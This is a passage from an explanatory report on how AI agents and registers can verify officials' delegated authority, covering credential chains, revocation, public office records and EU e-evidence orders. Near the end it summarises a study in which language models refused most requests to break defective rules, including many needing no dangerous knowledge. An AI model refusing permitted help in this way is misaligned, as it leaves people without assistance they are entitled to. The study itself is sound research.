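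In the port case, suppose the minister's credential for the director runs from 1 March to 31 December and does not let him delegate further. The agent receives the seven-day closure order of 10 June and checks it as follows.

1. **Start from a trusted source of power.** The agent's operator has stored an entry which says that the minister's key may close the port for up to 14 days and may delegate that power. The entry has no signature because it is part of the agent's own configuration.
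2. **Verify each signature.** The minister's key signed the credential, the credential names the director's key, and that key signed the order.
3. **Confirm that each grantor could delegate.** The stored entry lets the minister delegate. If the director had passed the power to his deputy, the chain would fail here.
4. **Intersect the limits along the chain.** The minister has up to 14 days and gave the director up to five, which leaves five.
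5. **Check dates and revocation.** The chain is valid from the latest start date to the earliest end date, which includes 10 June. The agent also looks for a notice that the minister has revoked the credential. On 10 June there is none yet.
6. **Compare the order with what remains.** The order closes the port for seven days and the chain supports five, so the order fails.

Suppose the clerk who prepared the credential wrote only "may close port", although the minister's decision limited closures to five days. Under SPKI's matching rules, if one authorization is more detailed than the other, the result keeps the detail, so "may close port" combined with "may close port for up to 14 days" allows up to 14 days. A 15-day closure would still fail the check, but the seven-day order passes. The agent checked the order correctly, but the five-day limit that would have stopped it is recorded only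 in the minister's file.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu call this gap between a grant and its technical form a persistent problem. A credential necessarily leaves out some of the conditions and purposes behind a grant, so a system can stay within its credential and still depart from what the grantor intended. Numbers are easy to encode, but a condition such as "only if a storm endangers shipping" would need a trusted weather report or someone's signed statement that there was a storm.

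SPKI's designers disagreed about how to control further delegation. Some wanted no control, because a holder who may not delegate can lend out the key instead. Others wanted a number limiting the length of the chain. The group chose a simple yes or no, partly because nobody could predict the right number. This choice suits the legal presumption that a delegate may not delegate further. In the London dockworkers' case, a credential giving the local board its disciplinary power would have had "no" in the delegation field, and a check would have rejected the port manager's suspensions.

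An AI can also use a chain to check one kind of procedural requirement, because SPKI can split a power among several keys and require signatures from a set number of them. If a statute required both the minister and the chief pilot to sign every closure, an order with only one of those signatures would fail the check.

### The power to create a power

SPKI assumes that anyone who may delegate a power may also use it. Ellison and colleagues saw no benefit in separating the two, because a delegator could create a second key and delegate the power to it. The computer scientists Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Marek Sergot separated them in work published from about 1999. In their framework, the power to create an authorization is distinct from the authorization itself, much as Hohfeld distinguished a legal power from a permission.

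Legal appointments depend on the distinction between holding a power and being allowed to grant it. A president who appoints judges has no power to decide a case. If a program accepted only powers that the president and the judge both held, it would reject every judgment. It has to compare the judge's credential with the powers the president may grant. Officials also shouldn't be able to gain a power by granting it to a second key of their own, because the law can prevent people from appointing themselves. To apply that rule, the program must be able to identify who controls each key.

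Firozabadi and Sergot also separated the time when someone issues or revokes a certificate from the period for which it has effect. A revocation can therefore be retroactive. If the minister ends the delegation from 9 June, closures that the director ordered in April remain valid, but if the revocation reaches back to 1 March, the April closures lose their basis as well. A court ruling that the delegation was void from the start would also remove their basis.

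Grants can also be retroactive, as Bondi's order for Halligan was meant to be. A framework with two sets of dates can represent such an order accurately, but it cannot determine whether the order was effective for the earlier period.

Another choice is whether revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, as Madhira would require. This is a sensible rule for a company that withdraws a faulty agent's access, but for public offices the result should depend on the law. If a French ministry revoked a departing minister's credential under this rule, all the delegations that the minister signed would fail too. That is generally right for a delegation of signature, which lapses when the minister leaves, but wrong for a delegation of power, which survives. The ministry could keep delegations of power valid by issuing them from a key that belongs to the office and passes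 to the next minister.

### Short-lived credentials and revocation lists

The minister cannot take back a signed file. After 9 June the director still has a copy of his credential, with a genuine signature and a December end date, so a recipient needs another way to learn that it is no longer valid.

Ellison and colleagues compare early revocation lists to the printed books of bad cheque accounts that supermarkets kept at their tills. The cashier accepted any account that was not in the book. With such lists, someone who stops a new list from arriving can keep using a revoked credential. SPKI therefore requires every list to have validity dates, and a recipient without a current list must reject the credential. It also forbids an issuer to replace a list before it expires, so that everyone who checks on the same day gets the same answer.

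That predictability delays revocations. If the ministry's current list runs from 8 to 14 June, the list cannot reflect a revocation made on 9 June until the 15th. When the ministry chooses how long a list should last, it has to decide how long it can let others act on a statement it knows to be false.

The alternative is a credential that expires so soon that nobody needs to revoke it. Farrell and colleagues suggest that short-lived attribute certificates might last hours, compared with months for identity certificates. The issuer can mark them to show that no revocation information will be available. The recipient also does not have to check a signed revocation list. But the issuer has to keep producing new credentials, so the director cannot close the port if the ministry's system is down that morning.

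SPKI also lets a recipient ask whether a credential is still valid when it is used. The recipient sends a random number with its question, and the signed reply includes that number, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

| Method | What the agent finds on 10 June if the ministry's system records the revocation on 9 June | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly revocation list | The delegation still appears valid | Revocations can take up to a week |
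| Credential renewed every morning | The director has no credential for 10 June | The ministry must issue one every day |
| Online check for each order | The minister has revoked the delegation | Every order depends on a working connection |

All three methods depend on someone at the ministry recording the minister's decision. If the letter of 9 June goes unrecorded until the 12th, the daily system issues another credential on the 10th, the online service replies that the delegation is valid, and the four-day closure passes the check. The technology can shorten only the delay between recording the decision and informing the recipient.

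Ellison and colleagues mention an objection from their co-author Ron Rivest, who argued that whoever accepts a credential takes the risk and should therefore decide how recent the evidence has to be. In the port case, much of the risk falls on the shipowner, who chooses neither the ministry's system nor the agent's settings. A port authority could reasonably demand an online check for a closure that will cost shipowners a lot, and accept a daily credential for a routine berth change.

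Bucci and Lu point out that even with an immediate check, the grantor may revoke a power just as someone uses it. They want rules, set in advance, on whether an action already under way may finish. They also want a system to refuse when it cannot complete a check. Refusing an order to close a port can be dangerous, because the storm that prompted the order may also have cut the connection to the ministry.

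### Credentials for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. Two of them are Internet-Drafts, documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many Internet standards. A draft is valid for at most six months and is only a work in progress. The IETF has not endorsed either draft.

Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, proposes a signed file that lists what an agent may do, within what limits and between what dates. An agent can delegate these permissions to another agent, but the second agent's permitted actions must be a subset of the first's, its spending limit no higher and its date range no wider. Unlike SPKI, the draft also sets a numerical limit on the length of the delegation chain. A recipient must normally reject the file if it cannot tell whether a delegated limit is at least as strict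 as the original, or whether the file has been revoked.

The draft includes a simple test of whether a whole number falls within a range, which would suit the port delegation. If the range were one to five days, a recipient could reject the seven-day order without interpreting the law. A recipient that cannot evaluate such detailed limits must reject the file and may not use its general list of permitted actions instead. A delegated file must also repeat every mandatory limit in the file above it.

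If the minister's own file had a mandatory 14-day limit, this last rule would rule out a credential that said only "may close port". The clerk would have to enter a number, and might then notice the five-day limit in the minister's decision. But a clerk who copied the 14 days would still produce a valid file, and the seven-day order would pass.

The other draft, *Operating Model Protocol (OMP) Core* (Adebayo and Apalowo, 2026), is closer to an official's situation. It starts from the fact that a secure record can prove that it named a certain officer as responsible for a decision, but not that the officer had the authority to make it. The protocol therefore links the decision to a "delegation instrument", such as a board resolution or a regulator's approval. The record includes the instrument's scope, issuer, dates and revocation status, and a digest that would reveal later changes to the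 document.

The system lets a decision go ahead only if it finds a valid instrument that covers it. Otherwise, it blocks the decision and records the reason, such as an expired instrument, an unknown revocation status, or an amount that was too high. An instrument attached after the decision must trigger a review, as Bondi's backdated order would have.

The protocol has two gaps that matter for official orders. First, its standard fields for limits cover types of decision, countries, products, risk and money, but not the length of a closure. The five-day limit would have to go into a custom decision type or a free-text description, which is harder for a program to check. Second, the check applies by default only when the system assists a human or refers the decision to one. Decisions that the AI system makes alone are exempt, and no officer's judgement can make up for the missing check. The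 May 2026 draft was due to expire on 14 November.

Adebayo and Apalowo acknowledge that the protocol "cannot finally adjudicate legal authority". They aim to let outsiders test a claim of authority, and in their April version they leave legal validity to courts and regulators. This modest aim is still useful. If the berthing office held a ship for a week, the owner's lawyer could see which delegation the office had relied on and find the five-day limit in it.

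Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current agent protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or organisations, with machine-readable legal instruments that a system evaluates whenever an agent acts. Each instrument could include the legislation and court decisions in force at that time. Someone would still have to turn those laws into rules, and the paper lists drafting among the proposal's limits and empirical validation among its open questions.

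### When the agent checks the official

Most of this work is about an agent that presents a credential for someone else to check, such as a supplier that receives the agent's order. In the port case, the director presents the credential and the agent checks it. The signatures and intersections work the same way, but three things change.

First, a missing credential means less for an official than for a company's agent. A company gives its agent permission by issuing the credential, so an agent without one has no permission. An official's power comes from the law, and the credential is only evidence of it. A British civil servant acting under the *Carltona* principle can have the power to sign an order without any delegation, while the harbour director still had a credential after he lost the power. An official's missing credential is therefore not proof that the official lacks competence.

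The trusted source of power also becomes harder to choose. In SPKI, it is the owner of whatever the credential gives access to, such as a computer. Nobody owns the power to close a port in this way, so the agent's operator has to read the statute and decide whose key to store. If the operator works for the harbour director, the director could have his own key stored as the source, and every closure he signed would then pass, however long it lasted. Someone outside the director's control should choose the stored key, and the agent should reject changes to it from the people whose orders it checks.

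Finally, the check may have to use a different time, because an agent's own permission usually has to last until it acts. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when the agent's limits are tightened. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, and if the system authorized the order under version 41 but the current version is 42, a gateway rejects the order before it reaches the market. Shajari tested the method with a simulated broker in one area of activity, so there is little evidence yet of how it would work elsewhere.

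The same rule could give the wrong answer for an official. A four-day closure that the director ordered on 8 June would ordinarily have stayed in force after his authority was revoked the next day. An agent that checked only whether he had authority on 10 June would wrongly let ships leave. It has to check whether he had the power when he made the order. Farrell and colleagues allow for this, since a recipient can check authority at a time other than the present.

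But the director could sign an order on 10 June and date it 8 June. His signature would be genuine, and an agent that trusted the date would find that he had the power. To prevent this, an independent service would have to timestamp each order on receipt. OMP requires such a timestamp for its own records.

### What a valid chain proves

A valid chain shows that the holders of certain keys made certain grants and that the order falls within the limits they recorded, but not that the law allowed them to make those grants. Suppose Bondi had given Halligan a signed credential for her 120 days as interim US attorney. A program would have accepted it if its stored entry recorded only that the Attorney General may make such appointments for 120 days.

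A more detailed entry could have allowed only one 120-day period per vacancy. With the record of Siebert's appointment, the program would have rejected Halligan's credential. But that entry would have relied on Comey's reading of the statute, which the Justice Department still disputes. The looser entry relies on the department's reading. A person has to choose between the two readings before the program can check anything.

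In the port example, too, someone had to record that the minister may delegate when the operator stored the minister's key. If that person misread the statute, the director never had the power to close the port, even though every signature in the chain is genuine.

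## Public records of offices and delegations

The harbour director's signed credential travels with his order, so the berthing agent relies on a file the director supplies. The agent could instead check his authority in a state record. The main advantage is that when a registrar corrects the record, everyone who consults it afterwards sees the correction, while old copies of a credential stay in circulation. But the agent still can't find anything in the record that the registrar has not yet entered.

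A list of office-holders shows who the harbour director is, which is evidence of title. Evidence of competence comes from a record of powers, which shows what the director may do. Governments publish both kinds of record, but rarely together.

### Lists of office-holders

The United States used to print a list of senior federal posts, the Plum Book, every four years. A public website replaces it under the Periodically Listing Updates to Management (PLUM) Act of 2022, according to *Chapter 13*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management. In July 2025 the site covered 10,540 positions at 171 federal bodies, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce Data* (2026). The Act requires eleven items for each position, none of which describes the holder's legal powers. They include the position's title, the holder's name, the pay, any end date for the appointment, and the name of anyone acting in a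 vacant post.

Agencies must update their entries at least once a year, though Government Executive's *OPM offers data guidance to help inform new federal executives website* (2024) reports that OPM recommends regular updates. A yearly update is too slow for checking acting officers, many of whom may serve for only 210 days. GAO found that the data omitted at least seven federal bodies and 130 Senate-confirmed positions, including the director of the Peace Corps, and that more than 600 entries contained inconsistent or inaccurate information. GAO did not check whether agencies had named the right people, so there may be further errors.

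The website labelled at least 70 people as acting officers, but the downloadable file labelled only seven positions as acting, and four of those were vacant. An AI agent would probably use the file. It would then mistake most acting officers for permanent ones and have no reason to check whether their acting terms had expired.

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, publishes its list in a form that is easier for software to use. Its mandates database covers political posts in local government, such as mayors, aldermen and councillors, and anyone can consult it for free. *Periodiek rapport mandatendatabank* (2026), from ABB, the Flemish agency responsible for local government, is the third periodic report on the 2025–2030 term.

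ABB's *LBLOD* describes the agency's wider programme to publish local decisions as linked data. Linked data gives each office, person and decision its own identifier and records the relations between them in a standard form, so a program can follow a link from a mayor to a municipality. Shared vocabularies define the terms. ABB's *Data modeling* explains that an "application profile" can add rules for a particular use, such as how many values a field may have or which list they must come from.

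According to the Flemish government's *Project initiatie document LBLOD*, the programme collects its data directly from local decisions. This should prevent some of the errors that GAO found, because nobody has to retype a decision into a separate personnel system. The mandates database records who is mayor but not what a mayor may order. However, because the programme also publishes decisions, it could in principle link each office to the council decisions that delegate powers to it.

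### Records of powers

Australian local-government law requires councils to keep registers of delegations. In Western Australia, a council's chief executive must keep a register of the powers delegated by the council to the chief executive and by the chief executive to staff. Whoever made a delegation must review it at least once every financial year. Queensland's registers are open to the public and must describe each delegated power and the statutory provisions behind it.

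Many Western Australian councils publish a document with separate headings for the statute that confers the power, the statute that allows the delegation, the delegate, the council's conditions and any right to sub-delegate. This is most of what an agent needs to know about competence. But the document is usually a PDF written for people, and it tends to name a position, such as manager of planning, so the agent needs another record to find out who holds that position.

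French ministries publish delegations of signature in the national *Journal officiel*, and prefects, who represent the state locally, publish theirs in a collection of administrative acts for their area. A delegation generally has no effect before publication, so an official who signs under an unpublished one lacks competence. Similarly, under the decree of 27 July 2005, heads of ministry departments can sign for the minister from the day after the *Journal officiel* publishes their appointment, or from the day the appointment takes effect if that is later.

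Software can download the text of the *Journal officiel*, but the limits on each delegation are written in ordinary prose. A typical delegation lets an official sign all acts within their responsibilities, except decrees. To apply it, a checker has to find another legal text that defines those responsibilities.

| Record | Coverage | Holder | Powers | Format | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US PLUM website | Senior federal posts | Yes | No | Website and data file | At least yearly |
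| Flemish mandates database | Political posts in local government | Yes | No | Linked data | Drawn from local decisions |
| Western Australian registers | Powers delegated to council chief executives and staff | Often only the position | Yes | Usually a PDF | Yearly review |
| French gazettes | Delegations by ministers, prefects and others | Usually by name | Yes, in prose | Text | A new notice for each change |

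### What an authority record needs

An authority record would combine the two kinds of information in one machine-readable entry. For the harbour director's delegation, it would need these fields:

| Field | Entry in the port example |
|---|---|
| Office | Harbour director, with a permanent identifier |
| Holder | The person appointed, with the dates of the appointment |
| Legal source | The sections of the port statute that let the minister close the port and delegate that power |
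| Subject | Closing the port to shipping |
| Place | This port only |
| Limits | No more than 5 days for each closure |
| Conditions | Written reasons |
| Right to sub-delegate | No |
| Start and end | 1 March to 31 December |
| Date of entry | 1 March |
| Signed instrument | A link to the minister's delegation |

The appointment has its own dates because a director can leave while the delegation to the office continues. The link to the instrument the minister signed lets a lawyer or an AI agent find terms that a clerk left out of the entry, such as the five-day limit.

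Without an identifier for the office, the records of delegations and office-holders may not match. GAO searched the PLUM data for the Commerce Department's "Office of the General Counsel" and found 16 officials. A search for "Office of General Counsel" found 11 different ones. An agent that matched delegations to office-holders by office name could easily miss the right person. The PLUM data do have an identifier for each person, but a software error creates a new one when someone updates a record.

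The Organization Ontology, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommended in 2014, has terms for offices and their holders. It defines a *post* as a position that exists whether or not anyone fills it. A separate *membership* connects a person with an organisation and a role, and can have start and end dates. The office of harbour director therefore keeps its identifier when the director changes, and still has an entry when it is vacant. The vocabulary has no terms for legal powers, such as the power to close a port for five days.

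The language eFLINT can describe those powers. Van Binsbergen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for writing norms from laws, contracts and policies in a form a program can execute, and based it on Hohfeld's analysis of legal powers. An eFLINT specification contains facts, acts and duties, and each act has an actor, conditions and effects. A program could model the harbour director's power as follows.

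1. The act is closing the port. The director is the actor, the ship's captain is the recipient, and each order supplies a number of days.
2. The conditions are that a delegation from the minister is in force and that the number of days is no more than five.
3. The effect is to create a closure, which gives the captain a duty to stay in port.
4. The minister's revocation is a separate act. Its effect is that the delegation is no longer in force.

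Once the program has processed the revocation, the conditions for a closure are no longer met, and nobody has to rewrite the rule about closures. eFLINT reports a violation when someone performs an act whose conditions aren't met. But an official who exceeds a competence hasn't necessarily broken a rule, so the agent's operator should treat that report as a sign that the order may have no legal effect, not as proof of wrongdoing.

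Formats for company use are less detailed. *Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company EMILIA Protocol, proposes a signed extract from a company's register of authority. The extract lists the person, the role, the permitted actions, a limit, the dates of validity and whether the register shows a revocation. This works for a finance chief who may release payments of up to 50,000 dollars. But the only limit in the current version is an amount of money, and it has no separate field for a place or a statute, so the port delegation would need an extension.

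### Effective dates and recorded dates

The minister revoked the director's delegation on 9 June, and the registrar entered the revocation on 12 June. Database designers use "valid time" for when a fact holds in the world and "transaction time" for when a database contains it. For an authority record, these correspond to an effective date and a recorded date.

Either date alone would mislead a reader. If the register stored only the effective date, someone checking on 12 June would see that the delegation ended on 9 June, but not that the register still listed it on the 10th. If it stored only the recorded date, the director would appear to have kept his power until the 12th.

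A check therefore needs two dates as well. Let *d* be the date of the order and *k* the date up to which the check takes entries into account. C(*d*, *k*) is "yes" if the entries made by date *k* show a delegation in effect on date *d* that covers the order. Three checks of a four-day closure then give these results:

| Date of the order (*d*) | Entries up to (*k*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 10 June | Yes |
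| 10 June | 12 June | No |
| 8 June | 12 June | Yes |

The first two rows concern the same order under the same law. Only the entries available to the check have changed.

On 10 June, the agent could know that the signature was genuine, that four days was within the limit, and that the register listed the delegation. It could not learn of the minister's letter from these records, but it could know how old its information was. If the registrar had last heard from the ministry on 5 June, the register contained no evidence about what the minister did on 9 June.

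Schrock makes this a formal requirement by separating four times: when an authority takes effect, when someone last checked the source, when someone issued the signed statement, and when the recipient evaluates it. Suppose a system signs a statement at noon about a person's role, but its only source is a staff directory last updated at six in the morning. The statement is then evidence of the person's role at six, and signing it again doesn't make that evidence more recent. An agent in the port example should likewise report on 10 June that the register, as updated on 5 June, lists a delegation. Reporting that the director has the power would claim too much.

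By 12 June the agent could have known that the director lacked the power when he signed. A four-day closure that began on the 10th would still have been in force, so a second check would have come in time to alert the ministry. The register could not have shown whether the minister would ratify the closure or whether a court would protect the berthing office for relying on the old entry.

The second check has to keep 10 June as the date of the order and change only *k*, because it tests whether the director had the power when he made the order.

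All of this requires the registrar to keep old entries. If the registrar replaces the delegation with the revocation on 12 June, nobody can repeat the check as it stood on the 10th, and the berthing office cannot prove what it saw. The registrar should also record a later court ruling as a new entry. If a court held in September that the delegation had been void from the start, the entry would have a recorded date in September and an effective date of 1 March.

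The PLUM website falls far short of this. Users told GAO that it lacks start and end dates for appointees, and OPM described each agency's data as a snapshot from the day the agency certified them.

### European orders for electronic evidence

The rules of competence in the EU's e-evidence regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, are simple enough to put into a program. The regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. An authority in one member state can use a European Production Order to require a service provider's office or representative in another to hand over data for a criminal case. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep data that an authority may request later.

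Under the text published by the Council of the EU, who can issue these orders depends on the kind of data. Subscriber data include a customer's name, address and payment details. Traffic data include the time of a message and the location of a device. Content data are the messages, pictures and files.

| Order | Who may issue it alone | Who must validate it if another investigating authority, such as the police, issues it |
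|---|---|---|
| Produce subscriber data, or data needed only to identify a user | A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor | A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor |
| Produce other traffic data, or content | A judge, court or investigating judge | A judge, court or investigating judge |
| Preserve data of any kind | A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor | A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor |

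In an example from ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out*, a prosecutor in Warsaw orders subscriber data from a hosting provider's representative in Dublin, and no Irish authority reviews the demand first. The same prosecutor could not order the customer's emails without a judge. Both orders might have a genuine signature from a real prosecutor, but the prosecutor's competence to issue them depends on the kind of data requested.

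The order reaches the provider as a certificate on a standard form, and an AI agent could check most of it in five steps.

1. Read which kind of data the order covers.
2. Read what type of authority issued it. The form has a box for each type.
3. Compare the two with the table above. If the order needs validation, look for the validating authority's details and signature.
4. Look up both authorities in public information from the European Commission. Each member state has to tell the Commission which authorities may issue and validate orders, and the Commission has to publish the answers.
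5. For content and most traffic data, check the offence. Its maximum sentence must be at least three years in the issuing state, unless it is one of certain listed offences, such as some terrorism and computer crimes.

A judge or prosecutor who issues an order must be "competent in the case concerned", but the agent could not check this because a list of courts does not show which court has a particular case. The agent also could not check whether the order was necessary and proportionate, as it must be, because the provider doesn't receive the reasoning on that point. Where the issuer has to notify an authority in the provider's country, only that authority receives the reasoning.

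Orders are even harder to check in an emergency. If someone's life is in imminent danger and there is no time for validation, the police may issue an unvalidated order for subscriber data, for data that identify a user, or for the preservation of any data, provided they could do the same in a domestic case. They must then seek validation within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict their use. The provider has to hand over data within eight hours, so it may have to act long before validation. According to a note on the form, nobody will tell the provider about the later validation. When it decides, the agent can check only that the police ticked the right box and gave a reason for the emergency.

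#### What a provider may question

A provider that finds a certificate incomplete or manifestly wrong can ask for clarification and need not produce the data until it gets an answer. It can also object that the order conflicts with legal privilege, press freedom or the law of a country outside the EU, or that it is impossible to carry out. None of these grounds expressly covers an issuer that lacks competence, although a missing judge's signature could well count as a manifest error. The provider may also give any other reason for not complying, and the issuing authority must then review it.

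If the issuing authority insists, it can ask the enforcing authority in the provider's country to enforce the order. Lack of competence is then an express ground for objection, and the enforcing authority may refuse to enforce an order that no competent authority issued or validated. It cannot raise this ground earlier, when it is notified of an order for traffic data or content. At that stage it can raise only four grounds: privilege and press freedom, a manifest breach of fundamental rights, the ban on trying someone twice for the same offence, and conduct that is not a crime in its own country.

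A provider can therefore refuse an order from the wrong authority and get a decision on its objection before it has to pay a fine. The regulation allows fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, but under the enforcement procedure the provider is fined only if it still hasn't complied after the enforcing authority has confirmed the order. A provider that complies in good faith is not liable for harm to its users that results only from complying. Handing over data under an invalid order is therefore less risky for the company than refusing a valid one, but not for the customer.

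Lawyers disagree more about whether private companies should have this role than about the rules. Sachoulidou (2024), in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters*, criticises the regulation for extending the privatisation of law enforcement. According to a summary of Loksa (2026), *E-Evidence Regulation in Force*, providers generally have no independent remedy against the order itself. If a company gives the first check to an AI agent, the customer's protection depends partly on how the company has configured that agent. But checking the issuer against a published table is probably among the safer parts to automate, because both sides can see what the right answer should be.

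#### The first months

Public information on competent authorities was incomplete when the regulation began to apply. Shortly before that date, Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One is approaching* reported that many of the national measures the regulation depends on were not yet in place, including the designation of competent authorities. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states on the day itself. A companion directive covers the appointment of someone to receive orders for each provider. According to the European Commission, member states had until 18 February 2026 to put it into national law. According to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026), Portugal published its law on 20 August, about six months late, and gave providers six months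 to make the appointment.

These gaps affect step four of the check. A judge's power to issue an order comes from the regulation, so a judge who is missing from a list may well have competence. A police force depends on its own state to define it as a competent authority, so an agent should treat its absence from a list as more serious.

The evidence that an order is authentic will also change. Authorities and providers will eventually have to exchange orders through a secure network of national systems, using qualified electronic signatures or seals. According to the European Commission, this becomes compulsory one year after it adopts the technical rules. Until then, orders can arrive by other secure means, with an official stamp or an electronic seal.

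Little is known about how often orders come from an authority without the power to issue them. Most early accounts concern preparation. For example, Agence Europe's *Implementing e-Evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues related to notifications* covers a report by Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, on problems with notifications, deadlines and differences between national systems. Member states must count the emergency orders that were not validated afterwards, which would be a useful measure of one kind of defect. The Commission's first annual report with these figures is not due until 2028.

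### What the records leave out

In France, a missing entry is strong evidence against an official's authority, because a delegation of signature generally has to be published to take effect. In Britain it may mean nothing, since officials who act for a minister under the *Carltona* principle need no written delegation. A register should therefore state whether the law requires every delegation of a certain kind to appear in it. Otherwise, an agent cannot tell whether a missing entry means that no delegation exists or only that it did not have to be recorded.

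Governments also delegate some powers in secret. NSPM-13, a classified US presidential memorandum from 2018, reportedly lets the Secretary of Defense approve some military cyber operations without asking the President each time. No public register will list such a document in detail. An official could give the agent a signed extract, but the agent would need to trust someone who had seen the original.

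Some conditions depend on facts that no register records, such as whether a storm endangers shipping. The same is true of the emergency rule in the e-evidence regulation, where a ticked box shows only that the police claimed an emergency.

A register entry can also look complete while relying on a disputed reading of a statute. In 2025, a US government register could have listed IEEPA as the legal source of the power to impose tariffs, with every field filled in. The entry would have reflected the government's own reading of the statute, which the Supreme Court later rejected. A field for pending court cases would at least have shown a checker that the entry was in doubt. It would not have helped at the time with the Homeland Security succession of 2019, because the error was in the department's own paperwork and nobody had yet challenged it.

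A check of public records needs three possible results: the records support the official's claimed power, they exclude it, or they do not settle the question. If they do not settle it, the agent should also say what is missing, because an official's absence from a register that may be incomplete calls for a different enquiry from an entry that is valid only in a storm.

### The legal weight of an entry

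The law can give an entry different effects, and the four-day closure of 10 June comes out differently under each.

If the entry is only evidence, the minister's letter ended the delegation on 9 June and the closure is invalid, whatever the register showed. The PLUM data appear to be only evidence, since the Act requires agencies to report appointments but does not make an appointment depend on the report. A recipient can use such an entry as a starting point but has no guarantee that it is right.

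If the entry itself makes the change, the revocation takes effect on 12 June and the closure stands. Recipients then get a clear answer from the register, because a revocation has no effect until it is entered. But a minister who discovers an abuse cannot stop the director until the registrar acts, and a computer failure could leave the director in power for days. A statute could reduce this risk by letting the minister make an urgent entry directly.

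A third approach leaves the revocation effective on 9 June but protects people who relied on the register. German commercial law has a rule like this for companies. If a firm withdraws a manager's registered power to sign for it but does not register the withdrawal, it generally cannot rely on the withdrawal against a customer who did not know about it. The firm bears the consequences because it could have updated the register.

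That rule needs some adjustment for official orders. For companies, it protects outsiders from the firm's delay in updating the register. If an outdated entry made the port closure binding on a captain, the state would benefit from its own delay. It would be fairer to protect the berthing office from liability for relying on the entry and let the shipowner claim compensation from the ministry that failed to report the revocation.

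Whoever can change an authority record can give an official apparent power or take it away. In the PLUM system, agencies' personnel staff enter the data and agency heads certify them, although Government Executive reports that agency heads may delegate certification for political appointees to their White House liaison. GAO found that some agencies had not certified their data by December 2025. A record that AI agents act on needs stricter control. The registrar should accept a change only with a court order or a signed instrument from someone entitled to make the change, and the harbour director should not be able to edit the entry that describes his own powers. Corrections should add an entry and leave the old one visible. Schrock points out that a dishonest authority could show different versions of a record to different readers, which independent witnesses could detect by comparing their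 copies.

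## How well AI models judge claims of authority

Even an accurate register helps an AI agent only if the agent looks up the right entry, compares it with the order and acts on the result. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this task. None of the studies below tests whether a model can judge if the issuer of an official order had the legal power to give it, but several test something close.

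### Rules from the wrong authority

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They used a model to write 1,290 short requests in which a user wants help breaking a rule. The rule is sound in the control cases. In the others, the user has a good reason to break it because the wrong body made it, its content is unjust, someone applies it unfairly, or the circumstances justify an exception. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and used GPT-5.4 to classify the answers.

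The 128 requests about "illegitimate authority" are the relevant ones here. They have five subtypes, which fall under different questions about an order.

| Subtype, as the study names it | The study's example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Just policies, power acquired inappropriately | A military junta imposes a sensible curfew | Title |
| Unjust policies, power acquired appropriately | An elected government censors the press | Content |
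| Unjust policies, power acquired inappropriately | An unelected religious council bans the internet | Title and content |
| Rule-making body lacks jurisdiction | A city council regulates interstate shipping by online retailers | Competence |
| Delegate has exceeded the scope of delegated authority | A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photos that airline policy allows | Competence |

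Only the last two subtypes concern competence. The second fits badly even by the study's own definition, which excludes bad laws passed by democratically elected governments.

Models helped the user in 32.9% of the illegitimate-authority cases and 4.2% of the controls, so they respond to such defects to some extent. But the study doesn't report results by subtype. The 32.9% combines cases about juntas with cases about city councils, so it doesn't measure how often models noticed that an issuer lacked lawful competence.

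Across all the defective rules, models refused 75.4% of requests, although they discussed the defect in 57.5% of their answers. "Refused" includes long, sympathetic answers that don't give the help requested. The 57.5% is probably too high, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 classified too many answers as discussing the defect. Some refusals were reasonable caution about the method, such as defeating a lock, but models refused 59.6% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge.

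The results for individual models show how loosely discussing a defect is connected to acting on it.

| Model | Discussed the defect, illegitimate authority | Helped, illegitimate authority | Helped, sound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 53.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.3% | 57.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 70.3% | 33.5% |

Gemini helped slightly more often than Claude but discussed the authority's standing about a third as often. GPT-5.4 usually discussed the authority's standing and almost never helped. Grok-4 helped most, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to break a sound rule, so its high score partly reflects a general tendency to help. All four models now have newer versions, which may behave differently.

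An agent that receives an order is in a different position from a model that advises someone who wants to evade one. A very cautious model might refuse both to help a captain leave a closed port and to enforce the closure, so its refusals in this study would not show which orders it would carry out.

The cases were also easier than many real ones. Pattison and colleagues kept a case only if a careful reader could confirm the defect from the text alone and no reasonable person could defend the rule. They would have rejected the harbour director's four-day closure, because nothing in it shows that the minister had revoked his delegation. They would also have rejected the tariff orders, because three Supreme Court justices defended them.

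### Revoked and expired permissions

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of revocation, though it uses invented computer permissions instead of official powers. A model is told who granted and revoked which permissions, then has to allow or deny a request. In each pair of tests, the same people hold the same permissions, the same revocation follows and the same person makes the same request, but the correct answers differ.

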